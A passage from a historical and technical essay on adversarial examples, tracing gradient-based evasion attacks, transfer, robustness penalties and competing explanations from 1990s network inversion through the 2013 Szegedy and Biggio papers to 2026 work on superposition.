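A second experiment used a more accurate network, which identified three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. It correctly classified 93% to 100% of test flowers, depending on the species. Lu and colleagues generated 240 inputs that the network classified as one species, *setosa*. All 240 had at least one measurement close to zero, which made them physically unreasonable.

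They explained both results as failures of extrapolation, which ordinary test data cannot reveal because those data come from the same regions as the training data. In a system that diagnoses faults, for example, the network might classify an unfamiliar fault as normal operation. The explanation is convincing for impossible flowers, but it would not have led anyone to expect errors on images almost identical to a photograph that the network classifies correctly.

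Lu and colleagues also tried retraining on a toy problem, where a network had to learn which points lie inside a triangle. They started with 40 random points, then four times added 14 correctly labeled points from the network's current boundary. The resulting boundary was much closer to the triangle than that of a network trained on 200 random points.

Inversion still produces such images with modern classifiers. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) made random-looking images that two digit classifiers assigned to a chosen digit with a probability of at least 0.9. The classifiers had accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%.

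### Using the gradient to explain a classifier

The clearest link between this kind of work and the later attacks comes from medical imaging. Polina Golland wanted to know how the shape of the hippocampus, a brain structure, differs between people with schizophrenia and people without it. She could train an SVM to separate the two groups, but its score did not show a doctor what the difference was. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, a 2001 NIPS paper, she asked how to change an example so that it looks more like the other class, with as little irrelevant change as possible.

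An SVM with a kernel maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in an abstract space and scores it by its position along a single direction, w. Movement at right angles to w has no effect on the score, so Golland counted it as irrelevant. A small change dx to the input moves the point in the abstract space, and she looked for the dx that causes the least irrelevant movement:

minimise dxᵀ(H − ∇g∇gᵀ/‖w‖²)dx, with the length of dx fixed

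The matrix H gives the squared distance that Φ(x) moves, and the second term subtracts the part of the movement that lies along w.

Suppose two features raise the score equally fast, with a gradient of (1, 1), but changing the first moves Φ(x) twice as far as changing the second. If H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and ‖w‖² = 2, the best direction is about (0.16, 0.99). This direction barely changes the first feature, because most of the movement in Φ(x) that feature causes is irrelevant.

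If every direction in input space moves Φ(x) equally far, the best direction is the gradient. Golland proved that this condition holds for linear kernels and, more surprisingly, for RBF kernels. Her formula for the RBF case is, apart from notation, the gradient that Biggio and colleagues used against PDF detectors twelve years later. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) used it again in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* and published their code.

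In the hippocampus study, the features were the positions of points on the organ's surface, so researchers could draw the gradient as a deformation of that surface. The main change was in the head of the hippocampus. The deformations for a patient and a healthy person were nearly the same but in opposite directions, as they should be if the classifier had found one consistent difference.

Golland's method gives a direction at a point, not a path to the other side of the boundary. It also relies on the classifier having learned a real difference between the groups, whereas an attacker can use the gradient even if it has no medical meaning. In her two-dimensional example, linear, quadratic and RBF classifiers agreed on the direction where there were plenty of data but disagreed where there were few. She took this as a reason to choose the model carefully.

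### Pictures that excite a unit

In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues applied a similar idea to single units inside deep networks. Their method, activation maximisation, searches for the input that makes a unit respond most strongly:

maximise h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the unit's output, and fixing the length of x at ρ stops the search from just making every pixel more extreme. If h is a weighted sum of the inputs, the x that maximizes it is the weight vector scaled to length ρ. For weights of 2 and 1 and ρ = 1, that is about (0.89, 0.45). No such formula exists for a unit several layers up, so the researchers used gradient ascent on x.

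Activation maximisation is close to the maximum-confidence attack, except that it fixes the distance from a blank image instead of limiting the distance from a real one. Erhan and his colleagues used it to see what a unit had learned, and they reported that people could interpret the responses of units in the higher layers.

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues opens with a question from this line of work, which is what single units represent. Szegedy's first experiment was reportedly activation maximisation starting from a photograph. People who used these methods hoped to get a meaningful picture, and because Szegedy started from a photograph, the lack of a meaningful change was informative.

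### Making networks less sensitive

Other researchers in the 1990s studied small input changes directly because they wanted networks to ignore them. A digit stays the same when a few pixels change, so a network that ignores such changes should do better on new examples.

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun's double backpropagation (1992) adds the size of the input gradient to the training objective:

L(x) + λ‖∇ₓL(x)‖²

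The first backward pass computes the input gradient. The second computes weight changes that reduce both the loss and that gradient.

Patrice Simard, LeCun and others published tangent propagation the same year. It reduces sensitivity only to changes that the designer selects, such as a slight rotation. Rotate a digit by a tiny angle, subtract the original, and divide by the angle, and the result is a list v of how fast each pixel changes. If the class should not depend on the angle, training adds the penalty

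λ(∇f(x) · v)²

which is zero when the output f does not change under rotation. The penalty has no effect on changes at right angles to v. With two pixels, v = (1, 0) and a gradient of (0, 5), it is zero, although the output is very sensitive to the second pixel. A designer might list a handful of such transformations, but a 28-by-28 image can change in 784 independent directions.

Engineers also trained networks on copies of the data with random noise added. In 1995 Christopher Bishop proved that, for small noise, this amounts to adding a smoothness penalty. If the noise n has standard deviation σ in each feature, it changes the output by about ∇f(x) · n. This averages zero, but its square averages σ²‖∇f(x)‖². The average squared error on noisy inputs is therefore approximately

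(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖²

The full expansion has another term, which depends on the curvature of f, but Bishop showed that it drops out near the best fit.

### Why smoothing on average is not enough

Minimising an average does not necessarily protect against the worst case. A network that reads 784-pixel digits might have an output between 0 and 1 and an input gradient of length 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each pixel would typically change the output by 0.05 and add only 0.0025 to the average squared error. A perturbation of length 1 along the gradient would change the output by 0.5 if the slope stayed the same, for example from 0.9 to 0.4. This perturbation typically changes each pixel by 0.036, about a third as much as the noise does. The noise has less effect on the output because hardly any of it lies along the gradient.

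Shortening the gradient reduces the effect of both random noise and chosen perturbations, so a strong enough penalty could give some protection. But training with noise does little to shorten the gradient once the noise adds little to the error. To keep the same chosen perturbation from moving the output by more than 0.1, the gradient's length must fall to 0.1. At that length, the noise adds only 0.0001 to the error, so training gains almost nothing by shortening the gradient further. This agrees with the later finding by Goodfellow and colleagues that training on random noise hardly helped against the fast gradient sign method.

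All these penalties also measure the slope only at the training examples. At an example where s = 10, a sigmoid unit with a weight vector of length 100 has a gradient of length 0.0045, so the penalty is negligible even though the decision boundary is only 0.1 away.

Drucker, LeCun, Simard and Bishop were trying to improve accuracy on ordinary data, and minimising an average is the right approach for that. They treated sensitivity to small changes as something training should reduce. They did not report that a network with good test results would change its answer after an alteration too small to see, and neither Linden's history of inversion nor Lu and colleagues' review mentions anyone who reported this.

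## What the deep-network papers added to earlier work

In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could fool a network on every image they tried. They also found that the altered images often fooled other networks, and that the networks' good test results did not reveal these failures. Earlier researchers had come much closer to some of these findings than to others.

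### Changes too small to see

Watermark attackers had already reversed a detector's output with invisible changes, but a watermark is itself an invisible change that somebody made on purpose. In earlier attacks on classifiers that learn from data, people could see the alterations. Spam recipients could read the added words. When Globerson and Roweis deleted pixels from images of digits in 2006, the digits looked like other digits. When Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a 3, it came to look slightly like a 7.

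The deep-network papers were therefore the first to show that invisible changes to ordinary photographs can defeat a learned classifier. Biggio and Roli don't dispute this, but they object that later researchers gave invisibility too much importance.

### Failure on nearly every input

For years, attacks on linear classifiers had almost always succeeded. In the 2004 experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, adding up to 20 words got all 481 spam messages past the ordinary filter. The evidence on neural networks was mixed, because plain gradient descent had stalled on most of the malicious PDF files tested in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues report that their attacks on deep networks always succeeded.

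Part of the difference in success rates comes from the function each group minimised. Biggio and colleagues minimised the network's output g, so their gradients contained the factor g(1 − g), which is close to 0 when the network is nearly certain. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the training loss for the wrong class. In a two-class network that loss is −ln(1 − g), and the factor becomes g, which is close to 1 when the network is nearly certain of the right class. Biggio's group could also only add keywords to a PDF, while Szegedy's group could make any pixel lighter or darker. The two success rates therefore don't show that image networks are easier to fool than PDF detectors.

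Szegedy and colleagues also chose in advance which wrong label the network would give, as when they made it classify images of other things as ostriches. Experiments on spam filters and PDF detectors could not have shown that this was possible, because those classifiers had only two classes and therefore only one wrong answer for each input.

### Transfer between models

Attackers had practised on surrogate classifiers since at least 2004, when Graham-Cumming trained his "evil" filter. The closest precedent is the experiment on PDF detectors, in which Biggio and colleagues got similar results when they trained the surrogate on the files' true labels instead of the target's outputs, since the target classified almost all the files correctly. The surrogate therefore didn't have to copy the target. Two classifiers that had learned the same task from different files shared enough weaknesses for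 an attack on one to work on the other.

Biggio and Roli call the 2013 experiment the first to show transfer, at least when the same algorithm trains on different data. Even with that qualification, they overlook the 2006 blending attack, in which Fogla and colleagues also trained their stand-in and the real detector on different data. Elsewhere in their history, Biggio and Roli credit the 2013 work with showing transfer between different learning algorithms, which it didn't test, because each surrogate was the same type of classifier as its target.

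Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by passing altered digits between linear models, networks with hidden layers and an autoencoder. The alterations transferred across more kinds of model than in the PDF experiment, but much less reliably. They caused few errors between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, whereas the PDF attack worked nearly as well through a surrogate as with full knowledge of the target. This is probably because Szegedy's group stopped at the decision boundary of the model they were attacking, and another model's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. When they enlarged the perturbations, transfer rose sharply.

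### Accurate models that fail close by

Security researchers had little reason to be surprised that an accurate classifier could fail under attack. Barreno and colleagues had pointed out in 2006 that attackers have an incentive to send inputs unlike the training data, and test accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier handles such inputs.

Szegedy and colleagues challenged a more specific belief. Yoshua Bengio had argued that a deep network's many layers let it generalise far from its training images, for example to the same object seen from another angle. His argument depended on the assumption that the network also classifies images very close to a training image correctly. That is, each training image x should have a small radius ε within which the network gives x + r the correct class whenever ‖r‖ < ε. Szegedy and colleagues say that many kernel methods rely on this kind of smoothness,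 and they present its failure in deep networks as their main result. Strictly speaking, some such radius nearly always exists, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its inputs. They showed that it can be so small that a person can't see the difference between a training image and a misclassified image just outside the radius. Xu and colleagues had stated the smoothness principle in 2008 but had not tested it.

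The two 2013 papers use "blind spots" to mean different things. For Biggio and colleagues, a blind spot is a region that the classifier labels legitimate although it contains few legitimate examples, and reaching it may involve a large change to the input. The blind spots Szegedy and colleagues found could be reached by changing an ordinary photograph very slightly.

### The same digits in both papers

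Both groups attacked MNIST digits, which makes it tempting to ask whose attack was smaller.

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One linear SVM, 3s against 7s | Six models, all ten digits |
| Training images | 100 | 60,000 |
| Goal | Lowest score within a budget | Smallest change that alters the class |
| Measure of size | L1 | Root mean square over the pixels |
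| Size | At most 5,000 grey levels in total | 0.058 to 0.14 on average |

With brightness running from 0 to 1, a budget of 5,000 grey levels is 5,000/255, or about 19.6. If the attacker spreads this evenly over all 784 pixels, each changes by 0.025, so the root mean square is also 0.025. If the attacker instead switches about twenty pixels fully between black and white, the root mean square is about 0.16. Szegedy's whole range lies between these two figures. In the other direction, a root mean square of 0.058 can correspond to an L1 size anywhere from about 3 to about 45, depending on how many pixels share the change.

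Even an exact conversion wouldn't be enough to rank the attacks. The figure of 19.6 measures how much the image had changed after 500 steps, but the SVM had classified the image as a 7 before then. Szegedy's figures are averages of the smallest changes the search could find. The models were also trained on different amounts of data and had to separate different numbers of classes.

Two later papers show how much the size of the change needed to fool a model depends on how it is measured. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s and needed an L2 size of 4.6 to fool it on 99% of test digits. Divided by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels, that is a root mean square of 0.164. Goodfellow and colleagues reached the same 99% against logistic regression on the same task by changing every pixel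 by 0.25, so their root mean square was also 0.25. Szegedy's most easily fooled linear model needed only 0.062, but that figure is an average of the minimum sizes for separate digits, whereas the other two are single sizes large enough for nearly every digit. Goodfellow's sign method also changes every pixel by the same amount, even those that hardly affect the score, so it needs a larger root mean square than necessary.

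Biggio and Roli later described the 2013 paper's digit experiment as the first adversarial examples on MNIST "against nonlinear learning algorithms", but the paper specifies an SVM with a linear kernel for that experiment. Its attacks on non-linear classifiers used PDF files.

### Does the change have to be small?

According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a security test should assume an attacker who makes the largest change allowed if it makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. As evidence, they cite Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to defeat several defences designed against minimal perturbations. Szegedy's transfer results also support their argument, since his perturbations fooled other networks far more often when they were larger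 than needed to fool the original network.

They go too far in arguing that minimal examples can give guarantees only against an average level of perturbation. This is true of the averages that Szegedy and colleagues published, but a tester can also record the smallest successful change for each image. If these sizes are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10 for four images, the average is 0.06, and an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can fool the model on two of them. If all four sizes were 0.06, the average would be the same, but that attacker would fail every time. The individual sizes are enough to plot accuracy against every budget, as long as the attacker knows the model and the search finds the true minimum.

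The deep-network researchers wanted small changes for a different reason. If an altered picture looks the same as the original, its correct label is the same, so the mistake must be the model's. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a stricter version of this argument. An 8-bit image file records brightness in steps of 1/255 and discards anything finer. They argued that if the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than one step.

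Keeping the change small is only one way to keep the correct label fixed. A malicious PDF file is still malicious after someone adds fifty keywords, because it still contains the exploit. Images have no equivalent test, and a maximum-confidence attack that allows large changes could produce a real 7. When Biggio and colleagues added their density term, they produced a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and a classifier that labels it a 7 isn't obviously wrong.

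However, the strict version of the small-change argument covers few experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each MNIST pixel by 0.25, which is about 64 of the steps in which pixel brightness is recorded. They defended this on the grounds that the digits stayed readable, but that is a judgement about the label rather than the size of the change. Tanay and Griffin add that the L-infinity norm is a poor guide to what people notice, because it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change in every pixel.

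An adversarial example must have the same correct answer as the original input. Biggio and Roli are right that this doesn't require the smallest possible change, but with images, the most practical way to ensure it is to limit how visible the change is. Without such a limit, the 2013 results would have been much less surprising.

### What statisticians asked in 2014

In November 2014 the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper by Szegedy and colleagues to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. His slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, include a record of the discussion, which he wrote up afterwards with a warning that he may not have credited everyone correctly. The record shows what people with a background in statistical theory found puzzling a month before the linear argument appeared.

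In his notes, Shalizi wondered whether it was fair to single out neural networks, and wrote that someone should try the same thing on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published attacks on SVMs the year before, but the notes don't mention them. Their attacks on PDF files defeated SVMs with both linear and RBF kernels, but didn't show that an SVM would fail on changes nobody could see.

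Another member of the group, Ryan Tibshirani, asked about stability, meaning how much a learned function changes when one training example does. Shalizi replied that stability concerns the risk, an average over all inputs, and not the function itself. Martin Azizyan added that a classifier could always be wrong on a dense set of inputs without affecting its risk.

Tanay and Griffin later gave an example of such a classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and is right about every irrational number but wrong about every rational one. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier gets a perfect test score even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. A classifier can therefore do well on tests and still have adversarial examples, but this doesn't explain why training would produce such a classifier. Goodfellow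 and colleagues also found evidence against the comparison with rational numbers. When they steadily shifted an image of a digit along the adversarial direction, the network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches rather than at isolated points.

David Choi asked whether adversarial examples might be a general feature of very high dimensions, where most of a solid's volume lies close to its surface. The outermost hundredth of a ball's radius contains about 3% of its volume in three dimensions and 99.96% in 784 dimensions. If the inputs of one class filled a 784-dimensional ball, nearly all of them would be close to a decision boundary.

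The calculation doesn't apply directly to real pictures, because they don't fill their space evenly. Researchers have pursued the idea anyway, usually under the name concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still treats the role of dimension as a question to test by experiment. It reports evidence that higher input dimension makes adversarial examples more of a problem, whether the attacker will accept any wrong class or wants a particular one.

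### Objections to the linear argument

The linear argument of December 2014 is close to the older theory of spam filters, since both add up the effects of separate changes on a weighted sum. If the linear argument fully explained the new examples, the deep-network papers would have added little beyond a striking demonstration. Tanay and Griffin raised three objections to the argument.

The effect of a perturbation grows with the number of inputs, but the score itself usually grows too. If an image has 100 pixels, each with a brightness of 1 and a weight of 0.1, the score is 10, and lowering every pixel by 0.1 reduces it by 1. With 10,000 such pixels, the score is 1,000 and the same change reduces it by 100, which is still a tenth of the score.

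To test whether having more inputs makes a classifier easier to fool, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, giving 51 times as many inputs. They trained a linear SVM on each version, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.164 and 0.155, and the changes were equally visible. This shows that adding inputs isn't enough by itself to make a classifier easier to fool. But enlarging an image adds little new content, so the test doesn't rule out that dimension matters in other cases.

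They also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and either solid black or solid white on the right. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and separated the classes perfectly. An image reaches its boundary only when the right half is turned grey, and changing the image further in the same direction produces a genuine member of the other class. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, and the linear argument doesn't predict which tasks will have them.

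Their last objection is that adversarial examples for linear and deep models look different. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon looks like fine random noise. The one that makes a linear model confuse 3s and 7s is easy to see and, in their view, resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had said that a person wouldn't readily connect it with either digit.

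*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) adds that multi-step attacks work better than the single-step fast gradient sign method. If networks were close to linear over the relevant distance, one step would work about as well.

These objections don't affect the linear argument's comparison between chosen changes and random noise. But the argument is much less able to explain why the boundary is so close to an ordinary photograph.

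Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that training can tilt the decision boundary. Suppose the first of two features is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. The classifiers g = x₁ and g = x₁ + 100x₂ classify all such data identically, because 100x₂ never exceeds 0.1 in size and so can't change the sign of g. But an example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is a distance of 1 from the boundary of g = x₁, and only about 0.01 from the boundary of g = x₁ + 100x₂. An attacker can cross the second boundary by changing only x₂, whose weight was barely constrained by the training data.

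Tanay and Griffin proved that a linear classifier's vulnerability depends on the angle between its weights and the line joining the averages of the two classes, and that this angle can be large without any loss of accuracy. In their experiments, strong regularisation reduced the angle. Szegedy et al. had similarly found that linear models took larger distortions to fool, but were less accurate, when training penalised large weights more heavily.

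### When the model learns its own features

Older security work had blamed regions with little training data, and its remedy was to reject anything too unlike the known examples.

Biggio and Roli describe a defence tested on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network extracted features from each picture, and an SVM used them to recognise 28 objects, such as cups and detergents. The defence was a version of the SVM that rejected inputs whose features were far from those of known examples. It worked only against small perturbations. Larger ones made the features of a picture of a laundry detergent indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

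Biggio and Roli, the strongest advocates of the security account, concede that most of the vulnerability in deep networks comes from the learned mapping from pixels to features, and that fixing it means retraining or redesigning the deeper layers. In the earlier spam and PDF experiments, people had chosen the features, and an attacker had to add real words or keywords to change them. The older theory didn't cover features that a deep network learns from data, which can change completely when the picture hardly changes.

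Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study by David Stutz and colleagues that further challenges the low-data explanation. The study found adversarial examples among realistic images as well as in the empty space around them.

Also in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns attackers exploit are often useful. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, networks rely on signals that predict the class well but that people can't perceive. In the best-known experiment, the researchers altered images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, such as a dog to "cat", then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The new network classified unaltered images correctly, so it had apparently learned real features of cats from the altered pictures of dogs.

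This 2019 result raised the possibility that when an invisible change alters a network's answer, the network has learned something real that people don't use. In 2013, such a change had seemed to prove that the network had learned something meaningless. The network's answer is still wrong by human standards, because people still see a dog in the altered image.

### Explanations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist, according to Salvatore and colleagues and to Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all point in independent directions, so activating one slightly activates others.

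In ordinary use only a few features are active at once, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Small effects add up in the same way in a padded spam message, except that here the features are inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training on adversarial examples reduced both. In ResNet18, a standard image network, versions trained to resist attacks showed signs of less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether changing superposition in ResNet18 changes its vulnerability, because nobody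 has a way to adjust superposition in a real network. They also used superposition to explain the 2019 result, arguing that an attack activates mixtures of individually useful features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in artificial tasks where they could control it precisely. Attacks produced perturbations that matched those predicted from the pattern of interference between features. Models trained on similar data developed similar patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. The paper presents this account as an addition to existing explanations, not a replacement.

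Salvatore and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned at least 90% probability to a chosen class, such as cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of one class fill only about 10 to 20. A region that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had class regions with fewer dimensions.

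The correlation is clear, but it may not be causal. If a network is easy to fool, the search has to change a noise image only slightly before the network classifies it as a cat. The collected images are then still almost pure noise, and random noise varies in every dimension. The high dimension could therefore partly be another measure of the same vulnerability.

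## Whether the ideas were inherited or found again

Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. published their attacks within a few months of each other in 2013, and their reference lists share no entries. Both groups experimented on MNIST digits but cited different publications by Yann LeCun for the dataset. This suggests that neither group knew of the other's work, although dates and testimony are better evidence than the reference lists.

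### What four papers cite

The table shows which older work each of four papers cites. For Mądry and colleagues, it uses the 2018 conference version.

| Older work | Szegedy and colleagues (13 references) | Biggio and colleagues (26) | Goodfellow and colleagues (19) | Mądry and colleagues (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of spam filters and intrusion detectors | None | Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, Fogla, Nelson and others | None | Dalvi |
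| Robust statistics, robust optimisation and minimax learning | None | Globerson and Roweis, and one other paper | None | Wald, Ben-Tal |
| Watermarking | None | None | None | None |
| Network inversion | None | None | None | None |
| Explaining or visualising classifiers | Erhan and others | Golland | None | None |

Biggio and colleagues drew heavily on earlier work and acknowledged it. They cite previous evasion attacks, note that these covered only linear and convex-inducing classifiers, and present their own method as extending them to other kinds. Blaine Nelson, one of the authors, had also helped write the 2006 classification of attacks and had led the work on convex-inducing classifiers. But the paper cites nothing on network inversion and gives no source for the input gradient of a neural network, which it derives with the chain rule.

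The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues cites almost entirely work on neural networks and computer vision. The cited papers closest to an attack are about looking inside a classifier. They include the 2009 paper on activation maximisation, whose first author, Dumitru Erhan, also co-wrote the 2013 paper. Both groups therefore seem to have come to the input gradient through research on explaining classifiers, Biggio's through Golland's work and Szegedy's through Erhan's.

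Szegedy and colleagues relate training on adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, a computer-vision practice in which a researcher finds the training examples that a model gets wrong and trains it again with more emphasis on them. Szegedy's group kept a pool of adversarial examples for each layer of a small MNIST network and continually replaced some of them with new ones. They report an improvement only when they altered the layers' outputs and trained the layers above on the altered outputs. Spam researchers had retrained filters on disguised messages eight years earlier, but those filters had no layers, and nothing in the 2013 procedure looks borrowed from that work.

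Goodfellow and colleagues used language closer to that of the older fields. They describe adversarial training as an adversarial game, as minimising the worst-case error, and as active learning in which a rule, rather than a person, labels new points by copying the labels of nearby ones. They do not cite Dalvi, who had modelled spam filtering as a game, Wald, who had minimised the worst case, or Linden, who had described retraining a network on counterexamples that a person labels.

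### What a missing citation can prove

A missing citation does not prove that a paper's authors were unaware of earlier work. The paper by Goodfellow and colleagues has question marks in two places where a reference failed to print. One reference was for MNIST, which they obviously knew. The other was for the traditional remedy for "rubbish" inputs, so they had in mind some older work that is missing from their reference list.

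The paper by Mądry and colleagues is an even clearer case. Its 2018 conference version cites Dalvi's 2004 paper among those showing that an adversary can manipulate a model's input, but its September 2019 revision doesn't. Mądry and colleagues must have known of Dalvi's paper in 2019, since they had cited it the year before.

Counting shared references is just as unreliable. The papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues have two authors in common, and the second is a direct sequel to the first, yet their reference lists share only one entry, the paper that introduced ImageNet. So the lack of shared references between the two 2013 papers is weak evidence that they arose separately.

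Ideas also spread indirectly. Biggio and colleagues cite no watermarking research, but they cite the 2006 paper by Barreno's group, which discusses attacks on watermark detectors. Mądry and colleagues don't cite Lowd and Meek, but they cite a 2016 thesis on robust learning by Lowd's student MohamadAli Torkamani.

A citation does not prove that an idea was inherited. Mądry and his colleagues credit Wald with the form of their problem, but they could have worked it out themselves before citing him.

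### The two discoveries of 2013

The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that the two groups found the effect independently. Biggio's paper appeared at a conference in September 2013, and Szegedy's went online that December. Szegedy recalls finding the effect in 2011, and Goodfellow has an e-mail about it from 2012. If these accounts are right, Szegedy could not have learned of the effect from Biggio's paper. Biggio's group could not have read Szegedy's paper before publishing their own, and there is no sign that they heard about the result privately.

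Biggio and Roli also explain how the security group arrived at its attack. The group had read the 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov attributed a PDF detector's robustness to its non-linearity, and wondered what would happen if an attack were designed for non-linear classifiers. The obvious way to design one was to use the gradient. Biggio's group published first, but by these accounts Szegedy had already found the effect. The order of discovery is less certain than the order of publication because the evidence for it is mainly what the participants remembered years later.

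Szegedy's group could still have seen Biggio's paper in the autumn of 2013, while they were writing. That might have affected how they presented their result, but not the discovery. Szegedy remembers planning a paper with "blind spots" in the title before either paper was published, so the phrase's appearance in both may not be a sign of borrowing.

The choice of algorithm doesn't suggest borrowing either. Biggio and colleagues listed gradient descent, Newton's method, BFGS and L-BFGS as well-known ways to solve their problem, and chose gradient descent. Szegedy's group used L-BFGS, but anyone trained in optimisation would have known both methods.

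Researchers from both groups agree that the discoveries were separate. Goodfellow calls Biggio's attack concurrent work. Biggio and Roli write of a "parallel discovery" from different premises, and refer readers to one of Goodfellow's talks for the same explanation. Biggio's group was trying to evade detectors, while the deep-network researchers were trying to interpret what networks had learned. Biggio and Roli's account is especially credible because their argument for the security field would have been stronger if the deep-network researchers had borrowed from it.

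Biggio's wording later became less even-handed. On one slide of his October 2025 keynote, *Wild Patterns: Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security*, he describes adversarial examples as "independently re-discovered" by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues, though on the next he calls the same work an "independent discovery". "Re-discovered" is fair if publication decides who was first, but Szegedy's recollection suggests that he found them before Biggio did.

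### The security field's timeline

Biggio and Roli drew a timeline with research on adversarial machine learning on one side and research on the security of deep networks on the other. Dashed lines connect findings that they consider related but independent. In the keynote version, Biggio numbers four matches, all with the 2013 paper on PDF files:

- gradient-based attacks, matched with Szegedy's paper
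- iterative attacks with a projection step, matched with a 2016 paper by Alexey Kurakin and others
- attacks through a surrogate, matched with a 2017 paper by Nicolas Papernot and others
- maximum-confidence attacks, matched with Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper

The timeline dates each paper by its peer-reviewed publication, so Szegedy's appears under 2014 and a gap of about three months looks like a year.

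Biggio and Roli's history also begins in 2004. The keynote version leaves out watermarking and network inversion, although both fields had published relevant methods by then. Biggio and Roli complain that deep-network researchers overlooked earlier work on security, but they themselves overlook earlier work in other fields.

The keynote also contains a factual slip. Biggio says that the 2013 digit experiment used a non-linear SVM with an RBF kernel, but the paper by Biggio and colleagues specifies a linear kernel. Participants' accounts are valuable evidence of what they were trying to do, but the technical details need checking against the papers.

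The claim of independence is also much weaker for the later matches than for the first. Goodfellow co-wrote Kurakin's 2016 work, and in lecture slides from the same year he credited Biggio with fooling neural networks. He knew of the earlier attack, even if he and his co-authors did not take the projection step from it. Carlini's co-author, David Wagner, had written about mimicry attacks with Soto in 2002, so he already knew that security researchers had studied evasion.

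### Techniques that appear twice

| Technique | Earlier work | Later work on deep networks | Acknowledged link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for an evading input | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Neither paper cites the other; both sides later described separate discoveries |
| Projected gradient steps | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Kurakin, 2016; Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Mądry's group credit Kurakin, not Biggio |
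| Surrogate models | Graham-Cumming, 2004; Fogla, 2006; Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Papernot, 2017 | Biggio and Roli pointed out the match afterwards |
| Query attacks on a boundary | Watermarking, from 1997; Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Boundary Attack, 2017 | Maho and colleagues traced the watermarking link in 2020 |
| Minimax training | Wald, 1939 and 1945; Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | Three papers from 2015; Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Mądry's group cite Wald and robust optimisation, but not Globerson and Roweis |
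| Training on attacked inputs | Dalvi, 2004; Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013; Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Szegedy's group cite hard-negative mining instead |

The projected gradient attacks of Biggio and colleagues and of Mądry and colleagues are similar, though neither came from the other. The first follows the full gradient, while the second uses only the signs of its components and starts from a random point within the perturbation budget.

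On the toy spam filter, the L2 and L-infinity attacks follow the same procedure and differ only in the norm. As before, g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, the message starts at (2, 1) and the budget is 1. Under L2, a step of length 0.8 moves the message to about (1.28, 0.64). A second step would put it 1.6 away from the original, so the attacker moves it back within the budget, to about (1.11, 0.55), where g is −1.24. Under L-infinity, with sign steps of 0.8 and no random start, the attacker moves the message to (1.2, 0.2), then past the budget to (0.4, −0.6), and then back to (1, 0), where g is −2.

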